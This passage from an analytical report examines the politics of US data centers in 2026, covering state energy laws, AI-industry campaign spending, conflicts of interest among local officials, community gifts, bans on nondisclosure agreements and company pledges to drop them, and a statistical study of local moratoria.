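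Legislatures can do more because they can bind commissions. Delaware News' *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (2026) summarizes four bills that Delaware's governor signed in August 2026. One puts very large electricity users in a separate rate class, so that they pay the full cost of the upgrades they need, and lets utilities cut them off first in an emergency unless they supply their own power. Another makes them produce or secure all of their own electricity, and a third bars them from job-creation tax credits. The fourth limits how much optional capital spending a utility can recover from households, which weakens the incentive to build that makes data centers attractive to utilities. Florida's SB 484, which also preserves local zoning power, directs the state's commission to keep the cost of serving very large customers off other customers' bills.

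These laws are good evidence that the industry has not captured state governments as a whole. They also apply the same rules to every large customer instead of leaving the terms to private bargaining, where a company can refuse an exit fee that covers the full cost, as Meta did in Louisiana. How well the laws work will depend on the commissions that carry them out.

In Texas, at least one large company quickly accommodated Governor Abbott when he turned towards a halt and an audit. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote to thank Abbott for the standards he had set and said they largely matched its existing practice. It promised to keep the costs of its projects off the bills of households and small businesses, to support new power generation and to use little water. It also promised to provide accurate and timely information about electricity use, water use and public incentives. Other companies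 have gone to court to keep such information secret.

OpenAI attached no figures, deadlines or penalties to these promises. Its promise about costs covers "OpenAI-developed projects", but OpenAI often runs its models in data centers that other companies develop. A commission that wanted to enforce the promises would still need to put the terms in a tariff or a contract.

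## Campaign money, job offers, gifts and officials' private interests

Companies that bargain with governors and utility commissions can also spend money to influence who holds office. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules instead of state laws. Companies also hire lobbyists and give money to the communities where they build, and some officials own land or businesses that benefit from a project. American law treats these four kinds of influence very differently.

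| Kind of influence | Usual rule | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign spending | A super PAC can raise and spend without limit if it does not coordinate with the candidate, and it must name its donors | Affiliated nonprofits need not name theirs |
| Lobbying | Paid lobbyists register and name their clients | Many cities and counties keep no register |
| Officials' private interests | Officials disclose a financial interest and abstain from votes that affect it | Penalties are often small |
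| Gifts to the community | Almost none, unless the promise is in a contract | The company can shrink or end a voluntary gift |

### What AI companies spent in 2026

Campaign spending is best documented at the federal level. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two rival networks. One of them, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from the AI company Anthropic. Congress doesn't zone land, but it could override state AI laws, and the two networks mainly disagree about whether it should.

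By August, more than $20 million from the AI industry had gone into state races, mostly from Meta and Google, according to the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies (cited in Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Leading the Future endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures and spent $800,000 supporting Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor of Kansas.

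Meta gave $65 million to four super PACs, which backed candidates of both parties, particularly in states considering AI laws or moratoria on data centers. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that the committees returned $25 million of it in July and August. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them.

The largest known spending on state races was for seats in the California legislature. California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million, and Grow California, funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the investor Tim Draper, spent $24 million (Wolffe 2026, *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*). Both groups backed moderate Democrats against candidates further to the left. At least nine business-backed Democrats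 won seats.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California Assembly, District 67 | $9.2 million from interest groups, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen, to help Mark Pulido and attack Ada Briceño | Briceño lost in the primary; Pulido won the seat |
| New York's 12th congressional district, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Alex Bores; about $15 million from Public First for him | Bores finished second |
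| US Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million from committees linked to Leading the Future for Darline Graham | Graham lost |

These totals leave out the county boards and city councils that vote on data centers, as well as spending on ballot questions. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

### Whether money changes votes or follows them

Most candidates backed by this money won their primaries. Molly White, a writer who tracks the spending, counted crypto and AI super PACs together in *Election results* and found that they got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats. However, 28 percent of the $133.8 million spent went to the losing side. A committee can get a high success rate by giving modest amounts to people who were going to win anyway, and the AI committees did a good deal of that. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated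 in late October that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

The spending can still do harm, since a lobby can back a near-certain winner to influence policy after the election, as in Bardhan and Mookherjee's model. But the Florida governor's race shows how little influence such spending can buy. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, the Republican frontrunner. Public First also ran ads for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws. Donalds has also proposed federal legislation to regulate data centers. Because the two networks' goals conflict, at least one of them will be disappointed if he becomes governor.

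The strongest evidence that money changed a result comes from the California Assembly race. Briceño had the state Democratic Party's endorsement, and her internal polls in April put her well ahead of Pulido. She says he advanced "because of the $10 million that was spent against me". As the losing candidate she has reason to blame the spending, and the polls were her own, but her claim is believable because few voters know much about state legislative candidates, so advertising can supply most of what they hear. Jenkins notes that most of the AI committees' ads do not mention AI, which fits Culpepper's account that business does best when voters are thinking about something else.

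Data centers were on voters' minds in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". Democrats used the issue widely. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding technology companies to account, and cites estimates that $60 million was spent on them. The count includes complaints about technology companies in general, so it overstates the attention to data centers, and the group wants candidates to run on this message. In Utah, Doug Fiefia made AI super PAC money an issue in his campaign and won his state Senate race in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The White House had earlier pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency.

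Money that supports regulation deserves the same suspicion. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending it on elections. Stigler's warning about industries that welcome regulation applies to an AI company that supports rules its smaller rivals may find harder to meet. In New York, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

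The threat of opposition spending may influence legislators more than donations do. Leading the Future targeted Bores because he had sponsored New York's AI safety law, and other state legislators who watched that race could decide to avoid AI legislation. Election results wouldn't show this effect, because it would consist of bills that were never introduced. Detecting it would require comparing what legislators proposed and how they voted before and after the spending, and the new California legislature has yet to pass a bill.

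Campaign money explains little about the local deals. Officials in Louisiana, Wisconsin and Oklahoma wanted the projects for their own reasons, and the records of those negotiations show no sign that a donation decided anything. For scale, the States Project, a Democratic group, reports in *2026 Election Results* (2026) that it raised $100 million for state legislative races, much more than Meta and Google are known to have spent on them.

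### Lobbyists and officials with a stake

Frederick County, Maryland, has a simple and useful lobbying rule. Its *Public Ethics Report January June 2025* lists council members' contacts with people who wanted something from them, with the date, names and subject of each. One entry records a council member meeting two people about a data center beside an electrical substation, and notes that the proposal conflicted with the county's plan and zoning. Another records a request to exempt a property from present and future data center laws. In DeForest, Wisconsin, where a data center developer offered trustees individual meetings, residents would have learned of the proposal months earlier from a log like this.

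The clearest finding against an official over data centers is from the city of Frederick, the county seat. In May 2026 its ethics commission ruled that Katie Nash, a council member, had broken three sections of the city's ethics law. It fined her $1,000 and ordered her to stay out of council business that might benefit her clients in energy or data. The fullest account is *Katie Nash Fined $1,000 in Frederick Data Center Ethics Ruling* in Miner Detail, a political blog that is plainly hostile to Nash but quotes the ruling at length. Out40, another local outlet, reports the same violations and penalty.

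Nash was a registered lobbyist for Vistra, a large power company, when she submitted an amendment in August 2025 that would have allowed data centers in the city for the first time. A lawyer for the developer Trammell Crow drafted the wording. In December the lawyer's firm submitted the same text in the developer's name, and Nash withdrew hers three days later. She argued that energy and data centers were separate industries, "like comparing roads to cars". The commission responded by citing Vistra's securities filings, which list large data centers as a source of growing demand.

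The commission dismissed the allegation that Nash had broken the law by presenting the developer's draft as her own work. The violations came from her outside interests. An official with no clients could therefore submit a developer's text word for word without breaking Frederick's rules. Louisiana's utility commission similarly adopted a motion that an Entergy executive had drafted. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the developer's intention is on record, but city policy has not changed, because Frederick still prohibits data centers. The commission that reviewed Nash's case also found that she was the driving force behind the proposal, so she was as much a supporter of it as a target of the developer's influence.

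Four port and county officials in Morrow County, Oregon, bought a local fiber-optic company, Windwave Communications, for $2.6 million in 2018. Windwave serves Amazon's data centers in the county, where Amazon's property tax breaks were worth nearly $70 million in a single year, according to Government Technology. State investigators found that Windwave's deals with Amazon brought in at least several hundred thousand dollars. Three of the officials denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $2,000 each to settle an ethics complaint, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Former Oregon officials will pay $2,000 each to settle ethics complaint* (2024). The ethics board overruled its staff and dismissed the complaint against the fourth, the port's former director.

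Oregon's attorney general made a larger claim, which is still in court, in a July 2025 lawsuit. It alleges that board members of the nonprofit that owned Windwave arranged to sell the company to themselves cheaply, knowing that Amazon's expansion would make it more valuable. Canby First's *Oregon Data Center Defendants Admit They Withheld Amazon Ties From State* reports that the buyers had a consultant's forecast of 2 percent long-term growth. A judge ruled in March 2026 that the suit could proceed (OPB, *Oregon AG lawsuit over Morrow County broadband deal moves forward*, 2026), without deciding whether the allegations are true. The ethics commission did not investigate Amazon, which says it dealt properly with its suppliers. If the state proves its case, it will have shown that the officials used what they knew about Amazon to cheat a nonprofit, not that Amazon paid them for tax breaks.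 Still, officials who sell to a company have an obvious reason to want it to grow.

Other accusations have not gone that far. In Utah, a civic group asked the attorney general to investigate Boyd Bingham, a Box Elder County commissioner who voted to transfer land for a data center, because the farm lender Western AgCredit held a lien on some of the parcels. Bingham says he did not know about the lien and denies any conflict (KSL's *Box Elder County commissioner responds to conflict of interest allegations*). In Texas, an official named Haden signed a preliminary agreement to sell his family's ranch to a land buyer after two data center groups approached the family. He says he filed a conflict disclosure the next day, as state law provides (Post-Register's *Private Deal, Public Questions*). Haden appears to have followed the rule, but it did not give residents any information while the talks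 were going on.

Few cases have been proven, and the penalties were very small. Part-time officials in rural counties usually have farms, businesses or clients, so some overlap with a project that covers hundreds of acres is likely. Shell companies and NDAs also make conflicts of interest harder for outsiders to spot.

Job offers are even harder to trace, because an offer can come long after the vote and nobody has to promise anything beforehand. None of these cases shows a developer hiring an official who had approved its project, or staff of a recruiting agency moving to a company they had recruited. Such moves would make sense, because people who negotiate for a state learn things that developers and site consultants would pay to know. Many states make former officials wait a year or more before lobbying their old colleagues, but these rules often let them take a job with the company immediately.

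### Gifts to the community

In October 2026, as politicians and residents turned against data centers, Amazon promised more than $1 billion over five years to the communities that host them. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services, announced the program and a pledge to stop using NDAs with government agencies in *The race our nation can’t afford to lose* (Garman, 2026). He also noted that places across the country were considering more than 100 moratoria.

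The pledge may not be an increase. Amazon says it had already spent more than $1 billion in communities with many data centers over the previous three years, according to Associated Press' *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash against rollouts* (2026). If both totals are close to $1 billion, spending would fall from about $333 million a year to about $200 million. Amazon puts its total American investment in 2025, including employees' pay, at more than $340 billion, so $200 million a year is about six cents for every $100 of that total.

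Individual gifts can be much smaller. When Amazon announced a $10 billion campus in Richmond County, North Carolina, it set up a $150,000 community fund, or $15 for every $1 million of investment. Fortune (2025) reported that the county commissioners approved incentives that could give the company cash grants every year for 20 years.

OpenAI has offered more in Pike County, Ohio, where the developer SB Energy plans a campus with about 8 gigawatts of computing power that OpenAI will rent for 20 years. OpenAI and SB Energy will each put $40 million into the community. OpenAI will also give about 844,000 students statewide $100 each in credits for Codex, its programming tool, worth up to $84 million. OpenAI puts the total benefits at more than $160 million.

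The credits should count for less than their face value. OpenAI pays only to run the tool, and pays nothing if students don't use the credits. The credits also introduce many future customers to the product. Few of those students live near the site, so the credits do little for the people who will have the noise and construction traffic. The $80 million for the community is more meaningful. If the campus costs as much per gigawatt as Meta's in Louisiana, it will cost about $80 billion, and the community money will be about 0.1 percent of that.

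A gift is fair compensation when it goes to the people a data center burdens and is roughly proportionate to that burden. The fire engine in Frederick County's agreement is a good example, since a data center adds to the fire department's work. When a government demands money in return for a land use permit, the US Supreme Court requires the demand to relate to the project's effects and be roughly proportionate to them. A company that volunteers a gift faces no such limit, so it can offer things that are unrelated to the data center and that officials will enjoy announcing.

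Nearly all of these payments depend on the project going ahead. That alone doesn't make them a purchase of approval, because a campus that is never built does no harm to compensate for. What the officials gave up is more revealing. Where a company's fund is much smaller than its tax break, as in Cedar Rapids, the community is getting back part of its own money under the company's name. A council has sold its approval if it would have refused the project without the gift and the gift does nothing to fix its reasons for refusing, even if every dollar goes to a school. Amazon's national pledge mostly covers places that have already approved its projects, so it can't have bought those votes, but it may make the next council friendlier.

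### Claims that foreign money is behind the opposition

Garman also wrote of "widespread reports" that other countries were seeding misinformation about data centers in the United States. The claim had circulated for months. In May 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called the opposition "not organic and local". On June 4, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee said there was "strong evidence" that foreign influence campaigns linked to China were partly responsible, and asked the administration to investigate.

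The two reports they cited came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, and Power The Future, a right-leaning group. The reports describe funding relationships, similar messages and shared ideology, but do not establish that any foreign government coordinated with an American campaign against data centers (Portuondo, 2026, *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*). When asked, President Trump said he was not worried that China was funding the movement. Food & Water Watch, which campaigns for moratoria, called the claims "disingenuous attacks" and attributed the opposition to energy bills, water use and pollution.

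OpenAI published a more specific report on June 10, *PRC-Linked Influence Operations Are Targeting AI Debates in the US*. Six House members cited it in July in a letter asking the Justice Department to look for violations of foreign lobbying laws (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). OpenAI may be well placed to notice such operations if they use its tools, although it also needs the data centers that opponents want to stop. China quite plausibly runs these operations, but an operation can target a debate without changing anyone's mind, and none of this evidence connects such an operation to a particular vote.

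By Carpenter and Moss's standard for claims of capture, the accusers have some evidence of intent and almost none of effect. The people who opposed the projects in Saline Township, Tucson and Coweta had local reasons, and the officials who heard them knew many of them personally. The accusers have a stronger argument about disclosure, because nonprofits that campaign against data centers can usually keep their donors secret. Tech Influence Watch notes that Build American AI, the nonprofit attached to Leading the Future, can do the same. A rule requiring all these groups to name their donors would settle more than another letter to the Justice Department.

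## Bans on secrecy and company pledges to end it

State lawmakers had spent most of 2026 trying to ban NDAs with government agencies by the time Amazon promised in October to stop using them. *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026) reported in August that legislators had introduced bills in more than a dozen states, but that only Delaware's legislature had passed a data center transparency measure. Unlike a pledge, which covers only the company that makes it, a ban stops officials from signing an NDA with any company.

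### What the laws and bills cover

| Measure | Who it binds | Which projects | What it does | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware SB 312 | State agencies, counties and municipalities | Data centers able to use 100 megawatts or more | Bans NDAs that keep project information from the public | Not reported |
| Florida SB 484, signed May 2026 | Cities and counties | Large data centers | Allows NDAs for up to 12 months | Not reported |
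| Pennsylvania governor's order, August 2026 | Agencies the governor oversees | Data centers | Bans NDAs | Not reported |
| Minnesota HF4077 | Local public bodies and anyone who represents them | Development that uses local money or borrowing | Bans NDAs; a body must disclose any it has signed | Not reported |
| Utah SB 318 | State agencies, counties, cities and anyone acting for them | Data centers of 20 megawatts or more that still need approvals | Bans written and oral NDAs | NDA is void; residents can sue |
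| North Dakota SB 2406 | Public officials and agencies | Data centers and other industrial projects | Bans NDAs | Company cannot get permits or zoning changes from the agency, and can lose a permit it holds |
| Wisconsin bill by Rep. Clint Moses | Local governments | Data centers | Bans NDAs | Not reported |
| Federal No Data Center NDAs Act | Members of Congress | Data centers | Bans NDAs signed to get information | None in the bill |

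Delaware's ban is probably not law. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) went to a Senate committee on May 11, and the legislature's record lists it as awaiting consideration there. Miller may have reported on this bill or a different one. The data center bills that News From The States described as passed concerned electricity and tax credits, and Delaware News listed energy bills in the package that Governor Matt Meyer signed on August 26. None of these sources reports that SB 312 was signed.

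Florida did enact a law, SB 484, but it still lets cities and counties sign NDAs lasting up to 12 months, according to WUSF's *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers* (2026). A 12-month limit would have shortened the secrecy in Menomonie, Beaver Dam and Coweta, where it lasted well over a year. It would not have helped residents of Rosemount, Minnesota, where the planning commission held its hearing on Meta's unnamed project five months after the city signed its NDA. The limit would work better if secrecy also ended when the developer filed its first application.

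In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro banned the agreements in August for agencies he oversees, Michigan Public reported. Of the Pennsylvania signers Huangpu had identified, only the cabinet secretary works for the governor. Shapiro could issue the order without the legislature's consent, but a later governor can cancel it the same way.

Minnesota's bill, by contrast, covered local bodies but not state agencies. Those bodies included school districts, port authorities and economic development authorities, and the bill also covered their employees, elected officials and other representatives, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Nondisclosure agreements could become no-nos for municipalities*. The sponsor, Emma Greenman, then met the associations of cities and counties to discuss unintended effects. The League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of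 Nondisclosure Agreements* reports that, as a result, a House committee limited the bill to projects financed at least partly with local money or borrowing. Under that version, a developer that wanted only a rezoning and paid for its own roads and pipes could still have asked for an NDA.

The most thorough text is the Utah Legislature's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026). It covers any person or entity acting for a city, which would probably include a nonprofit recruiter like the one in Beaver Dam, and it counts oral understandings as NDAs. A city that signed a forbidden agreement would have to post it online within 30 days and keep it there for five years. A city that obeyed the ban would have nothing to post, though, and its officials could still choose to keep quiet. The ban also applies only to agreements with a "prospective data center". Beaver Dam's NDA with Balloonist,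 a shell company, mentioned only a "project", so an official there could not have known that such a law applied without knowing what the company wanted to build. North Dakota's bill avoids this problem by covering industrial projects in general.

Representative Tom Barrett's bill in Congress, the *No Data Center NDAs Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is the narrowest. It would bar members of Congress from signing an NDA to get information about a planned data center, and ethics committees would write the detailed rules. Members of Congress do not rezone land or grant tax abatements, so the bill would change little in a county. Unlike the Utah and Minnesota bills, however, it usefully covers NDAs with state or local governments as well as with companies. Louisiana's legislators signed NDAs with their own state's recruiting agency.

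### Who opposed the bills

Miller attributes much of the difficulty to business groups. They did not have to win a public argument, because a bill fails if the legislature runs out of time. Kertscher reported that a bill Moses introduced in Wisconsin in January 2026 got no hearing. In Minnesota, nobody spoke against HF4077 at its committee hearing in March, and the committee approved it without audible dissent. Jonathan Cotter of the Minnesota Chamber of Commerce opposed it in a letter, arguing that a developer assembling several parcels is especially vulnerable once owners know who is buying. The bill reached the House floor but did not become law.

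*North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed* (Beach, 2026), published on the eve of a special session in September, describes a fuller debate in that state. Governor Kelly Armstrong, a Republican, said the bill would let the state-owned Bank of North Dakota keep a farm's loan application confidential but not an ethanol plant's. This is a fair criticism of a ban that covers every industrial project. Armstrong supported an amendment that would still allow NDAs for information that state law already treats as confidential or exempt from disclosure. But officials who signed such an NDA could no longer choose to release the exempt documents it covered. With the amendment, the bill would mainly prohibit promises to hide public information, which are mostly unenforceable anyway.

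Armstrong also said the state's open-records law already prevents such NDAs, but conceded there is "debate about the enforcement side of it". The sponsor, Senator Tim Mathern, wanted the penalty because breaking the records law has few consequences. Terry Effertz, who leads the industry group TechND, objected that the penalty could "halt or unwind a project" over paperwork. Opponents also thought it unfair to punish a company because an official broke the law.

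That last objection is weaker than it sounds, because the company usually writes the NDA and insists on it, so it is well placed to check whether the agreement is legal. Effertz's objection to revoking a permit after construction has started is stronger, because workers and the town would lose too. An opponent could also search old files for an NDA to stop an otherwise properly approved project. A fine, or a new hearing with the information made public, would be more proportionate.

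Applied Digital, which builds data centers in the state, said its NDA there lasted about six weeks, while it worked out whether the project was viable, and ended as it entered permitting. Mathern said residents near Harwood learned of the project only six weeks before the company planned to break ground. Both statements can be true, because a short NDA does not guarantee residents much notice. A law that limits only an NDA's length may therefore not give them the notice they want.

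### What the companies have promised

In March 2026, Microsoft became the first large technology company to give up NDAs with local governments. By then, five Wisconsin communities had signed NDAs for possible data center projects, according to *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026). In late spring, Google, Amazon and Meta told an Ohio legislative committee that they still needed NDAs, according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*.

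On September 30, Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle to ask about agreements that conceal tax incentives and exemptions from environmental and zoning laws (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Raskin Probes Big Tech’s Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements*, 2026). Amazon announced its pledge two days later. The letters may have hastened it, although more than 100 proposed moratoria already gave Amazon sufficient reason. Raskin could not compel answers while in the minority. Democrats won the House in November, so he will probably chair the committee from January and be able to issue subpoenas.

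Google and Meta have since softened, though less clearly. Cooter (2026) reported on October 23, in *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans*, that both said they would be more open. In November, Google joined Amazon and Microsoft in pledging to "end or phase out" NDAs with local governments, according to Focal News' *Amazon, Microsoft, Google to end NDAs with local governments on data centers* (2026). Phasing out is a weaker promise than ending, and it has no date. The pledges followed an investigation of secrecy in Georgia. WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) describes a Google agreement with a county water authority that had many pages blacked out. Ending NDAs would not necessarily make those pages public, because a company can still claim under records law that its water use is a trade secret.

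In *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, published on November 5, two days after the midterm elections, OpenAI pledged not to use NDAs. It had been preparing the policy since August, according to a Reuters story that appeared in Chinese in 凤凰网's *OpenAI调整数据中心选址政策* (2026), so the election probably influenced the policy's timing more than its content. OpenAI says it will still seek narrow protection for security information, trade secrets and "proprietary or competitively sensitive information", as quoted by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. The last category could cover a great deal. Google treated its Virginia data center's water use as proprietary, and a company could do the same with peak electricity demand.

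OpenAI also promised to share construction plans and noise projections before building begins, but that may be after the council has voted. It asked lawmakers to limit developers' use of NDAs. Such a law would also bind its competitors, but the request is still useful when business groups are fighting these bills.

Saxena's survey of company pledges includes none from Oracle. Oracle vice president TJ Ciccone argued at an industry event in May that the public process brings out all the relevant information "NDA or not". But at the hearing in Rosemount, the applicant's consultant would not name the company. Among the specialist developers, Stark Power said it does not plan to use NDAs for a proposed data center in Mandan, North Dakota. David Tolson, who runs DBT Data, said his company won support in a community that had rejected five earlier projects because their backers would not disclose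 the end user and other details. This is the developer's own account, but it suggests that secrecy can also lead communities to reject projects.

### What the pledges leave in place

The data center in Port Washington, Wisconsin, shows how little a pledge may change. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* (2026), which projects 902 megawatts of computing power by the end of 2028. Vantage is developing the campus. In July 2025, Oracle and Vantage each signed an NDA with the state's recruiting agency, WEDC. OpenAI signed neither, so its pledge does not cover them. Both NDAs came after the city's announcement and can protect only what the companies told the state later, so Saxena overstates their role in writing that the project "still rests on" them.

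**Agreements already signed.** OpenAI's promise applies to future sites. Novaknown reported in October that Amazon had not said whether it had released agencies from existing NDAs. Amazon's agreement with Pima County can run until March 2028. A short letter from the company would free the county to speak, at almost no cost to Amazon.

**Partners and contractors.** WIRED found an NDA with a contractor on an Amazon project, and Amazon did not answer when asked whether its pledge covers contractors who negotiate for it, according to Novaknown. Bisnow reports that many developers cannot name their end user, even after announcing a project, because the technology company made them sign an NDA. Officials who are free to talk may therefore not know who the end user is. Technology companies could solve both problems in their contracts by releasing developers from those NDAs and barring them from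 seeking NDAs from officials.

Microsoft's promise concerns local governments. In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, the village had no NDA. Microsoft's was with WEDC, the state's economic development agency, so the promise as reported would not have prevented it. Moses plans to add WEDC to the bill he will introduce in January. "A state agency is not accountable to the local government," said Michael Beaster, a Port Washington alderman who opposed the project there. Company pledges also cannot end NDAs that a state agency writes itself, and Louisiana's agency has said it will keep using them.

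A company that has pledged not to use NDAs can still sign one through a shell company, and nobody can accuse it of breaking the pledge until someone identifies the shell's owner. When Willowbend Capital was negotiating with Little Rock, for instance, no public record tied it to Google. A ban on governments signing NDAs works better here because it applies whoever the other party is.

Officials can agree orally to say nothing, or look at a document without taking a copy. Utah's bill would have made such an agreement illegal, but a resident would have had to find out about it and prove it in court. Officials can also stay silent without any agreement. PBS Wisconsin reports that Port Washington, which had no NDA, obstructed requests for public records.

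### Which rule would have changed a decision

Pima County and Rosemount are the best cases for testing these designs, because both governments made an important decision without the public knowing who would use the site. A ban would have removed the clause that required Pima County to keep its talks with Amazon secret. But Amazon could still have stayed silent and let the developer do the talking, and the supervisors would have cast the same 3–2 vote with the same information. In Rosemount, city staff were helping to promote the project, so they might have kept Meta's secret without a contract.

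A duty to disclose would have done more in both places. In 2026, Minnesota lawmakers considered a bill by Senator Erin Maye Quade (SF 4296) that specified what information the public must have before the hearing on a data center's final approval. But in Rosemount, the final hearing came after the rezoning, and the dozens of residents who objected were too late to stop it. The duty should therefore apply before the first binding vote, whether on zoning, a subsidy, a land sale or a utility contract. Officials would have to publish the intended use, the real owner, the end user if there is one, and the expected peak electricity and water use. If a company refused to supply these facts, officials would not vote on its proposal. Rosemount might still have approved Meta's campus, as its planning commission did after hearing the objections, but residents could have objected while the land was still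 zoned for farming.

Such a rule should drive away fewer projects than a ban that starts with the first phone call. By the time of a rezoning, the developer usually has an option on the land, which answers most of Cotter's concern about parcels. A company comparing three states could still do so quietly. The company that left Columbia County, Wisconsin, when a town chair insisted on a public process might have stayed under such a rule. The rule would still have drawbacks, since a developer may want neighboring land later, and a state acting alone might lose some companies to its neighbors. The pledges reduce that risk, because a state gives up little by banning secrecy that Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI say they no longer want.

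On November 18, Pike County, Ohio (2026) published draft terms for the campus that SB Energy plans to build for OpenAI and asked for public comments before signing. The headline figure is $1.5 billion in payments to schools and local governments, in return for a 15-year property tax exemption on each building. Residents can work out from the terms that only $120 million is due regardless of what the company builds. The rest is about $5.4 million a year per building and assumes 17 buildings, so if SB Energy built only five, the total would be about $526 million.

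The draft also estimates 2,500 permanent jobs with an average salary of $110,000. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had told reporters that a site in southern Ohio would bring 2,500 permanent jobs averaging $80,000. Before the county signs, residents can ask it which salary figure is right.

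## How far local resistance has succeeded

Between January 2017 and October 2026, local governments in 445 American counties, about one in seven, adopted 603 moratoria and other restrictions on data centers, 534 of them in 2026. The number of restrictions suggests that developers have not firmly captured local officials. Miklian matched the restrictions to 2,191 data center projects to find out when local governments act and whether their restrictions stop construction.

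The total overstates how often officials have refused outright, because most restrictions are pauses of a few months to a year. By August 2026, the National League of Cities had found 76 local governments that had attempted a moratorium or ban, but only three that had adopted a permanent one (Route Fifty, *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds*, 2026). Part of the 2026 surge may also come from better record-keeping, since Miklian's list draws on a systematic search made between May and July of that year. Some of the pauses may not survive a lawsuit. Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* (2026) found that 59 percent of 348 moratorium texts, covering data centers, solar and wind farms and battery storage, did not define what they were pausing. Still, local governments had rescinded only six of the 603 restrictions by October.

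### When local governments act

In an ordinary month, about one county in a thousand sees its first restriction. Miklian found that this monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher, or about 18 more counties per thousand, in the month a project was announced and the five months after. The increase was 0.38 points in the following six months and 0.49 points after a year. Opponents therefore have their best chance in the first six months, and the developer often chooses when that period begins. In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, the state signed its secrecy agreement 18 months before the announcement.

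Miklian found no project on record in 256 of the 445 counties that adopted restrictions. Another 147 had a project by the time of their first restriction, nine got one later, and the dates were unclear in 33. The 256 counties without a recorded project are weak evidence against capture, because developers may never have tried to influence officials there. Some of them may also have had projects that were not public, since Miklian's inventory depends on public records. The 147 are better evidence, because a local government imposed limits even though somebody wanted to build.

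Counties with a recorded project were still much more likely to act, with 27 percent adopting a restriction compared with 10 percent of other counties. The data cannot show whether officials in the 73 percent of project counties that adopted none wanted the project, lacked the legal power to pause it or were influenced by the developer.

Campaign groups may spread restrictions from place to place. Waterloo, Iowa, paused new applications seven weeks after nearby Linn County did. Residents had pressed for the pause after learning that their city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. Miklian found higher adoption rates among neighboring counties where the same opposition group worked, but the estimate is based on only five adoptions and its margin of error includes zero. Miklian also did not track where refused developers went next, so some local victories may only have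 moved a project to a county with less resistance.

### Whether restrictions stop construction

Miklian could date the announcements of 898 projects. Of these, 110 were in counties where a local government adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. By October 2026, construction had started on 18 of those 110 projects (16 percent) and on 370 of the other 788 (47 percent).

Most of that gap could exist simply because 86 of the 110 projects were announced in 2026 and had at most ten months to begin construction. Suppose that restrictions had no effect, and that 10 percent of projects announced in 2026 had started by October, compared with 60 percent of earlier ones. About 23 of the 110 projects would then have started, or 21 percent. If 250 of the other 788 were also announced in 2026, about 348 of the 788 would have started, or 44 percent. The rate for the 110 would be about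 half the rate for the others, even though restrictions had no effect.

Miklian therefore compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size. The gap shrank to 7.89 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 16.75 points fewer starts to 1.99 points more. That range includes both a substantial effect and no effect. Only 15 of the 110 projects had a full year of follow-up, so a clearer answer will require more time.

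Developers canceled a larger share of the projects that faced an early restriction, 24 of 110 compared with 71 of the other 788. But ten of those 24 cancellations came before the restriction, so the restriction did not cause them, and another six came in the same month as the restriction. Miklian also matched projects to restrictions by county, which is imprecise because a city's pause does not bind the rest of its county. The study counts the Nebius project as restricted, although Independence, Missouri, exempted it from the city's pause. Without that project, the estimated gap rises slightly to 8.76 points, and the interval still includes zero.

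Miklian had expected restrictions to work best where residents had organized beforehand, and found the opposite.

| Projects facing an early restriction | Number | Construction started | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition on record before the restriction | 71 | 17 | 1.35 points fewer starts |
| No opposition on record before the restriction | 39 | 1 | 20.16 points fewer starts |

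Miklian's explanation is that residents often organize only after a developer has applied for a permit, when a pause on new applications would come too late to affect the project. Where officials acted before anyone protested, the project was probably at an earlier stage. Those officials may also have disliked data centers from the start, in which case their willingness to refuse mattered more than pressure from residents.

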